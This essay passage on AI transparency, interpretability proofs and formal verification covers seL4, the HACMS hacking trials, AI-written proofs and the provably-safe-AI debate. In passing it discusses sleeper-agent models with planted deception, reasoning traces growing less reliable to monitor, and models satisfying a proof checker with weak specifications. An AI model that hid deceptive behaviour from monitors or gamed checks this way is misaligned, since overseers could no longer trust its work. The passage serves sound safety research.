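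Muehlhauser's last open question was how much a system's transparency depends on the interface through which people inspect it. He noted that an unclear display was partly to blame when the crew of an American warship, the USS *Vincennes*, shot down an Iranian airliner. A LessWrong commenter doubted that better tools would help with neural networks. The commenter argued that even the most amazing tool for training them would still produce a black box unless it also supplied a formal model of the network's behaviour, in which case nobody would need to run the network. This standard is too high, because a sparse autoencoder falls far short of a formal model but still gives researchers something to examine that the raw weights do not.

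The right interface also depends on who is using it. In his second post, Winfield listed five groups who need transparency: users, safety certifiers, accident investigators, lawyers and expert witnesses, and the wider public. An elderly person should be able to ask a care robot why it has just done something and understand the answer. An investigator needs a detailed record, like the data from an aircraft's flight recorder. Winfield was helping to write a standard, P7001, for the engineering association IEEE. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) presented a draft that treats transparency as measurable and testable. Testers could use such a standard to establish that a robot gives its user an explanation, but it is harder to test whether the explanation describes what actually caused the robot to act.

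### Safety without understanding

One LessWrong commenter wondered whether transparency had become a "lost purpose", a means that people keep pursuing after it has stopped serving its end, in this case safety. A sufficiently complex system may be too much for anyone to check, even if its design is transparent. The commenter proposed checking each layer of a system separately and choosing tasks whose results are easy to verify. Sorting is one such task. A computer can check that a million items are in order with only 999,999 comparisons, though it must also confirm that no item has gone missing. Neither check requires knowing how the sorting program works.

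The reply was that checking a system layer by layer already requires transparency, because engineers must know what the layers are and how they fit together. This answers the first idea but not the second, because people can use an opaque system safely if they can check every answer before acting on it. This works for sorted lists and formal proofs, but not for a business plan or a medical recommendation whose effects will take years to appear.

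The commenter who complained that names and comments in code mislead reviewers also proposed an alternative to reading the code. Two teams would build the same system separately and test each other's finished program without seeing its code. Then each would test a disguised copy of its own program, believing it to be the other team's. This might well catch careless mistakes. But both teams would start from the same design, as the commenter acknowledged, so neither would be likely to notice a danger that the designers had overlooked.

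### From understanding to proof

People can sometimes prove things about a neural network without understanding it at all, though if transparency makes proof possible, understanding the network better should let them prove more. In *Armando Tacchella on Safety in Future AI Systems*, Muehlhauser asked about a method that Tacchella and Luca Pulina published in 2009 for proving that a small neural network's output stays within a safe range.

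The method replaces exact numbers with ranges. For example, a formula much simpler than a network is *x* − *x*², where *x* is between 0 and 1 and the output must stay below 0.8. Since *x* and *x*² both lie between 0 and 1, their ranges allow a difference as high as 1, which would break the limit. This is a false alarm, because no actual value of *x* breaks the limit, and it can be removed by splitting the range of *x* in two. If *x* is between 0 and 0.5, the result is at most 0.5. If *x* is between 0.5 and 1, then *x*² is at least 0.25 and the result is at most 0.75. This proves that the output stays below 0.8, although the bounds are still loose, since the true maximum is 0.25. Tacchella said that the method gave no further insight into which neuron carries out which "reasoning rule". It did show users where a faulty network broke its limits.

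In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested whether understanding how a model works makes proofs about its performance shorter. They trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each transformer had one layer, and their average accuracy was 99.9 per cent.

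The researchers examined the weights and found that the networks give more "attention" to larger numbers and then copy whatever they attend to. On average, each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it. For the input 63, 62, 62, 62, the 63 therefore gets 3.4 parts out of 6.4, or just over half, despite the three copies of 62.

The simplest proof uses none of this and runs a network on every possible input. There are 64⁴ inputs, about 16.8 million, and running them all takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations. A second proof uses the network's structure. Gross and colleagues showed that the network must be right about an input if it is right about certain simpler inputs, which contain at most three different numbers. This proof needed only about 34 million operations and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95.3 per cent. They then tried 100 shorter strategies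 that relied more heavily on their explanation of how the networks work. One of the better ones needed about 2 million operations but guaranteed an accuracy of only 70 per cent.

The guarantee fell, even though the networks were no less accurate, because the researchers had to assume the worst about everything their explanation left out. If a hundred small errors each push a result up or down by 1 at random, they mostly cancel and typically add up to about 10. A proof that cannot rule out all of them pushing the same way has to allow for 100. When Gross and colleagues simplified several parts of a network separately, the worst case was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the guarantee became worthless. They found that explanations closer to what a network does gave better guarantees for proofs of the same length, although the clearest of these trends accounted for only about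 41 per cent of the variation.

This is close to a negative result for anyone hoping to prove a large language model safe. The networks had only one layer, and errors can build up through the dozens of layers in a large model. Even the 95.3 per cent guarantee allows for nearly 790,000 wrong answers among the 16.8 million inputs. The task also had a complete specification, "output the largest number", and nobody has one for most of what people ask a language model to do.

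The method may be more useful for judging explanations of how a network works. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends this use because a researcher who has misunderstood a network will get a weak guarantee or a long proof. Proof then serves as a test of understanding, which reverses the order in the common view.

### How much of a language model people can explain

The easiest way to follow a language model is to read the reasoning it writes before it acts. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, presents evidence that this reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what the model is doing. Researchers therefore have more reason to study models' internal calculations.

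Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, attempted this for a model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They tried to split its weights into simple pieces that add up to the original, so that the model needs only a few of them for any one input. To check that the rest were unnecessary, they removed them in whatever combinations an automated search found most damaging. This resembles the worst-case reasoning of Gross and colleagues, although a search, unlike a valid proof, can miss the worst combination. Many of the pieces had a recognisable function. Bushnaq and colleagues traced how the model chooses between words like "his" and "her" and how it closes brackets, and they rewrote by hand a part involved in predicting emotions. This is more than the common view of neural networks in 2013 would have suggested was possible. But leading models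 are thousands of times larger, and the researchers wrote that much remained to be understood even about how networks of this kind use their parameters.

In their survey, Barez and colleagues concluded that many behaviours remain unexplained and that the most detailed methods are impractical for the largest models. Building one kind of readable stand-in for a model with 9 billion parameters can take thousands of hours of processor time. Training a leading model takes millions, so computing time may be a smaller obstacle than the fact that researchers often study the stand-in instead of the model. Two networks can give the same outputs by different calculations, so finding no mechanism for deception in the stand-in does not show that the model has none. Taylor's extracted rules had the same weakness in 2005. Barez and colleagues recommended interpretability as one safeguard among several,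 not as a guarantee.

Inspection has nevertheless caught deceptive behaviour that standard tests missed. Barez and colleagues described "sleeper agents", language models in which researchers had planted such behaviour. Other researchers detected it from the models' internal activity. They knew that it was there and roughly what it was, which made their task easier than finding a harmful goal that nobody had planted.

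## How much assurance formal verification gives in practice

In 2014, Muehlhauser asked people who verify systems for a living how much confidence a proof adds, a question he had not answered in his October post.

### What the specialists guessed in 2014

In *Benjamin Pierce on clean-slate security architectures*, Muehlhauser asked Pierce, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, about SAFE. Pierce and his colleagues were designing this computer's hardware and software from scratch to resist attack. They had hoped to verify the operating system's actual code, but it was too large and changed too quickly for a small team. Instead they proved properties of simplified models, for example that a program's secret inputs cannot influence its public outputs, and tested larger parts of the system with random inputs.

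Pierce gave a score of 1 to a well-engineered, road-tested system without any proof, and 8 to a fully verified operating system. He gave a finished version of SAFE "maybe a 4". He didn't give the verified system a 10 because a proof assumes that the hardware works, and an attacker with access to the processor might use a hair dryer to make it fail. To get above 8, he said, engineers must also limit the damage when an assumption fails. The scale has no units, so a score of 8 doesn't mean that a verified system is eight times as safe.

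Muehlhauser then raised an objection he had heard from sceptics, that many security holes come from dangers nobody thought to put in the specification. Pierce accepted that a proof does not remove these dangers, but he would still bet "quite a bit of money" on the verified system, because people who write a specification have to think carefully about what the system must do. In his example, the benefit came from writing the specification, before any proof. He had helped to write Unison, a program that keeps files on two computers the same. Its specification said that when the program stops, every file must either match its other copy or be exactly as it was before. The program might stop at any moment, for instance because the network fails, so this rule had to hold all the time. The programmers had to take extra care in many places, such as preparing a file in a temporary location and then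 moving it into place in a single step. Pierce thought that finding all those places afterwards would have been almost impossible.

In *Emil Vassev on Formal Verification*, Muehlhauser asked how much assurance verification adds, giving the example of a space probe that might have a 70 per cent chance of completing its mission after testing alone and 90 per cent if engineers had also verified it. Vassev, a researcher at the Irish software engineering centre Lero, said that formal methods reveal flaws early, improve the safety requirements and help engineers design better tests, and that together these might produce a system with "up to 99% safety guarantee". He gave no figure for testing alone, so his answer doesn't show how much verification adds. Going from 98 to 99 per cent would halve the risk of failure, while going from 70 to 99 per cent would divide it by 30.

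Both answers are guesses by people who work in the field and believe in its methods. The team that verified the seL4 kernel has firmer evidence because it recorded how many bugs it found and how much time it spent.

### What the seL4 proof found and cost

Klein's team kept the seL4 kernel small by running file systems, device drivers and much else outside it. *seL4*, the team's account of the project, reports 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code in the kernel, compared with a few million lines of code in Linux.

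They described the kernel at three levels of detail. The top level specifies what the kernel does. For example, it may choose any ready task to run next. The middle level specifies how the kernel makes that choice, which is by searching a queue for each priority. The bottom level is the C code, which does the same thing with memory addresses. Using the proof assistant Isabelle, the team proved that the middle level permits everything the C code can do, and that the top level permits everything the middle level can do, so the C code never does anything the top level forbids.

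Comparing the C code with the middle level revealed 160 bugs. The team had found only 16 of them by testing, early use and automatic analysis of the code. Most were simple slips, such as typing errors, but many could have crashed the kernel or let an attacker in. This is good evidence that a proof finds bugs that testing misses, although a kernel that had been in use for years would probably have had fewer left to find. The team also changed the specifications about 500 times while proving that the top two levels agreed, and about half of those changes corrected errors in the algorithms or the design.

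People often say that the seL4 proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines. *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification*, on the blog of the seL4 developer Gernot Heiser, objects that this exaggerates the effort. Nine of those years went into tools and libraries that other projects can reuse, which leaves 11 for seL4 itself. People wrote 165,000 of the lines, and software generated the rest. The developers estimated that building and verifying another similar kernel would take eight person-years, about twice the usual estimate for building one without a proof. The later proof of integrity took a twentieth of the original effort, so it would have taken one person between six months and a year.

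Changing a verified program can require a lot of work on its proof. The team wrote one small new function in a day and repaired the proof in less than a week. Another change affected less than 5 per cent of the code but took a person-year to reprove, because it broke rules that the whole proof relied on. This is one reason Klein advised against what he had heard called "post-mortem verification", which means trying to verify a system after it is finished. If the proof then reveals a serious problem, it may be too late to change the design.

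The developers assumed that the compiler, the assembly code, the hardware and the code that starts the kernel were correct. They wrote that the proof takes "7500 lines of C code out of the equation", so an attacker has to look for a mistake in the assumptions or the specification.

### Uncertainty that a proof cannot remove

Klein explained the value of a proof to Muehlhauser using a distinction from John Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI. Engineers may be unsure whether a system is correct and what will happen to it in the world. Even a perfect system can fail if a part overheats or someone drops it into a volcano. Verification makes it more likely that the system is correct, but doesn't prevent these physical failures.

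Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 70 per cent chance that the specification captures what people need and, after thorough testing, a 96 per cent chance that the program meets it. If these are independent, the chance that the system is correct is 0.70 × 0.96, or about 67 per cent. A proof that raises the 96 per cent to 99.99 per cent lifts the total only to about 70 per cent. If the engineers instead improve the specification until it has a 90 per cent chance of being right, the total rises to about 86 per cent. A 5 per cent chance that a part breaks or something else goes wrong outside the program would lower all these totals, taking the 70 per cent to about 66 per cent.

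A proof helps much more when the specification is good. If the specification has a 99 per cent chance of being right, the same proof raises the total from about 95 to 99 per cent, removing about four-fifths of the remaining risk. Klein said more generally that verification is most useful where engineers can state the requirements precisely. The calculation also leaves out Pierce's observation that work on a proof improves the specification. If so, a verification project raises both the chance that the specification is right and the chance that the system meets it.

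### Verifying a small part of a large system

Engineers can sometimes choose a part of the system that can be specified precisely and verify only that part. Fisher described one such design to Muehlhauser, in which a small program that follows logical rules sits above the components for vision, planning and steering. The planning component produces several plans, and the logical program chooses between them. Because the reasons for its choices are explicit in its rules, engineers can prove why it makes a choice as well as which choice it makes. They might prove that it never picks a route it has recorded as blocked. But if the vision software reports that a blocked road is clear, the program will still follow its rules and send the vehicle into the obstacle.

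Even this small part was hard to verify in 2014. Fisher wanted to prove statements such as "when someone makes a request, there is at least an 80 per cent chance that the robot will recognise it and intend to reply within 30 seconds". His group could verify either the program's reasoning or the probabilities, but was still working on verifying both together.

Klein suggested using two controllers. In a drone, for example, a complex controller does the flying while a simple, verified one checks that the drone stays within safe limits. If the drone leaves them, the simple controller takes over and lands it or flies it home. Nobody needs to understand the complex controller, which could be a neural network. The design requires a safe state that the simple controller can recognise and reach in time. A drone can usually land, but the equivalent is much harder to identify for an AI that advises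 millions of people. Klein said that the solution "doesn't work for everything". He also thought that if a system's behaviour could be truly unexpected, engineers could not verify that it was safe, and people would have to deal with it more as they deal with one another.

### Attacking a verified helicopter

The American military research agency DARPA tested verified software against professional hackers in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, in which Klein's group took part. According to DARPA's *HACMS*, the defending team took a hobbyist's quadcopter, used formal methods to rewrite about 80,000 of its 100,000 lines of code, and divided the software on its main computer into separate partitions. Before these changes, an attacker who broke into one piece of software could reach everything else. The hackers failed to break into the modified quadcopter.

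The defenders then did the same for Little Bird, an unmanned helicopter made by Boeing. Boeing's engineers had believed the original was safe from cyberattack, but the hackers soon took control of its flight computer. The hackers had six weeks to attack the new version and failed. DARPA then gave them access to the partition that ran the camera, as if they had already broken in, but they couldn't get out of it or disrupt the rest of the helicopter. They failed again when the helicopter was flying with two test pilots on board.

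DARPA says nobody has hacked the system since. *The Fracture Project* (2017), a report by Draper, the engineering laboratory that led the attacking team, credits the defenders with "an unprecedented level of security against many important classes of attack", but adds that the final systems still had vulnerabilities. Some came from communications, most of which the programme had left out of its scope. Others came from people who were not experts in the tools and thought they had stronger guarantees than they did.

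The specifications also had faults. One aircraft could leave the area its software was supposed to keep it inside. The attackers could make a ground vehicle crash into obstacles, because the defenders had poorly modelled how quickly it slowed down. Better proofs would not have prevented these failures, which are the kind that the invented numbers illustrate. It is also unclear how much of the programme's success came from proof, since the defenders rewrote the code and divided it into partitions at the same time. Even so, the programme is much stronger evidence than the guesses of 2014, because skilled people tried to break the systems and reported what they found.

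### AI-written proofs

Klein hoped in 2014 that software would generate programs from specifications and prove them correct. Language models can now do this for small programs. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) collected 12,504 specifications and tested nine models on most of them. One task is to write a program that adds two numbers written as lists of binary digits. The specification requires the answer to be a valid list of binary digits whose value is the sum of the two numbers. The model must write both the program and the proof. If the proof checker rejects them, the model gets the error messages and tries again, usually for up to five attempts in total.

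The models did best in Dafny, a language in which automatic solvers fill in much of the proof. In Dafny, 82 per cent of the tasks were solved by at least one of the nine models, compared with 44 per cent in Verus, which verifies Rust programs, and 27 per cent in Lean. Max Tegmark, one of the researchers, has publicised these combined figures, but the best single model solved 67.5 per cent in Dafny, 30.9 per cent in Verus and 17.9 per cent in Lean.

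By May 2026 the Lean figures were out of date. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026), a master's thesis that Tegmark supervised, reports results on 423 of the Lean tasks, chosen for the quality of their specifications. Under roughly the original conditions, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved 24.6 per cent of them, only slightly more than the 22.5 per cent GPT-5 solved in 2025. Yao then let the model reason before answering, search a library of existing theorems and build on its earlier attempts. It solved 60.3 per cent with up to ten calls per task, at about 15 cents a task, and 95 per cent with up to 50 calls. So most of the improvement came from the way Yao used the model and from the extra attempts.

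These programs are tiny compared with an operating system. Bursuc and colleagues wrote that most of their tasks need fewer than 100 lines of code. Researchers are moving on to harder programs, and the system in *WybeCoder* (2026) can make progress on verifying heapsort, a sorting routine that repeatedly rearranges data in memory, with hundreds of calls to a model. But the difficulty may grow faster than the size of the program. Heiser's post cites a finding that the length of a proof written with a proof assistant grows with the square of the length of its specification. seL4's specification has about 4,900 lines, so its proof might be 10,000 times as long as the proof for a 49-line specification. Dividing a system into independent modules would shorten the proof, but Heiser doubts this is possible for a kernel like seL4, where almost everything is connected.

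Weak specifications also become more of a problem when proofs are easy to produce. When Bursuc and colleagues read a small sample of successful solutions, they found that about 9 per cent of the specifications were too weak and another 15 per cent were poor translations from another language. *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* shows how easily a specification can be too weak. Suppose a sorting routine must return a list of the right length, in ascending order, using only numbers from the original. A routine that turns 1, 0, 1 into 0, 0, 1 meets all three conditions, although the correct result is 0, 1, 1. A person would be unlikely to make that mistake, since they know what sorting is for, but a model that only has to satisfy the checker could submit such a routine.

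### The dispute over provably safe AI

Tegmark had predicted that AI would make proofs easy to produce. In *Provably safe systems*, he and Steve Omohundro used this prediction to argue that proof is "the only path to controllable AGI". They thought neural networks were too messy to prove things about, so in their plan AI would discover useful methods and rewrite them as ordinary programs with proofs attached. Computer chips would run only programs that had proofs, and drones and machines that make DNA would not operate without a proof of safety. They suggested starting with problems that are easier to specify, such as proving that nobody can get into a computer without a valid password.

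Andrew Dickson replied in 2024, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. His example was the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. Its engineers used formal verification to show that bugs would not make the onboard software fail, but they did not prove that the rover would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the chance of failure only from about 50 to 40 per cent.

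Dickson thought the most serious threats from AI would be even harder to rule out by proof. To prove that a new virus is harmless, he argued, researchers would have to simulate its effects on a human body over several years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Researchers would also need to measure the body they were simulating. Mapping a millionth of one human brain took years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data, enough to fill more than a thousand ordinary laptops.

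One critic of Dickson's post called this unfair, because advocates of proof had proposed something narrower, such as a machine that provably cannot make certain known pathogens. That would be much easier to specify. But Tegmark and Omohundro had also written that AI would not produce biochemical designs "unless they were provably safe for humans", so Dickson was answering a claim they had made.

Omohundro replied to Dickson that engineers already build safe bridges without simulating every atom. They follow design rules, and a proof assistant could check that a design obeys them, so nobody would have to trust the designer. Another critic objected that the rules work because bridge designers want their bridges to stand up. An AI that wanted a bridge to fall could look for a design that obeyed every rule and still collapsed. Omohundro agreed that current engineering rules would not withstand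 a powerful adversary, and said this was why people need stronger ones. He also said that proof could not prevent physical failures, but could put limits on how likely they are and how much damage they do. He said his main aim was to protect software, hardware and infrastructure from attack by AI, and that he did not want to start by deciding which DNA is safe. This goal is more plausible than the one in the 2023 paper, but it is also smaller, because an AI could still cause harm through people or machines that the protected infrastructure does not control.

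Others who like formal verification have been wary of the larger claim. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, favoured a mixture of approaches and complained that many papers "substantially over-claim". Quinn Dougherty, who worked on the vericoding benchmark, treats proof as one of several layers of defence, because other layers must deal with mistaken specifications and physical attacks. He wants to use proofs that are cheap to produce to strengthen ordinary software, such as the programs that control remote access to computers, and so make it harder for an AI to take control. He doesn't propose to prove that an AI is safe or has good values.

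The HACMS results best fit Dougherty's position. The defenders' rules about which parts of the software were allowed to communicate held up, but their model of how a vehicle slows down did not.
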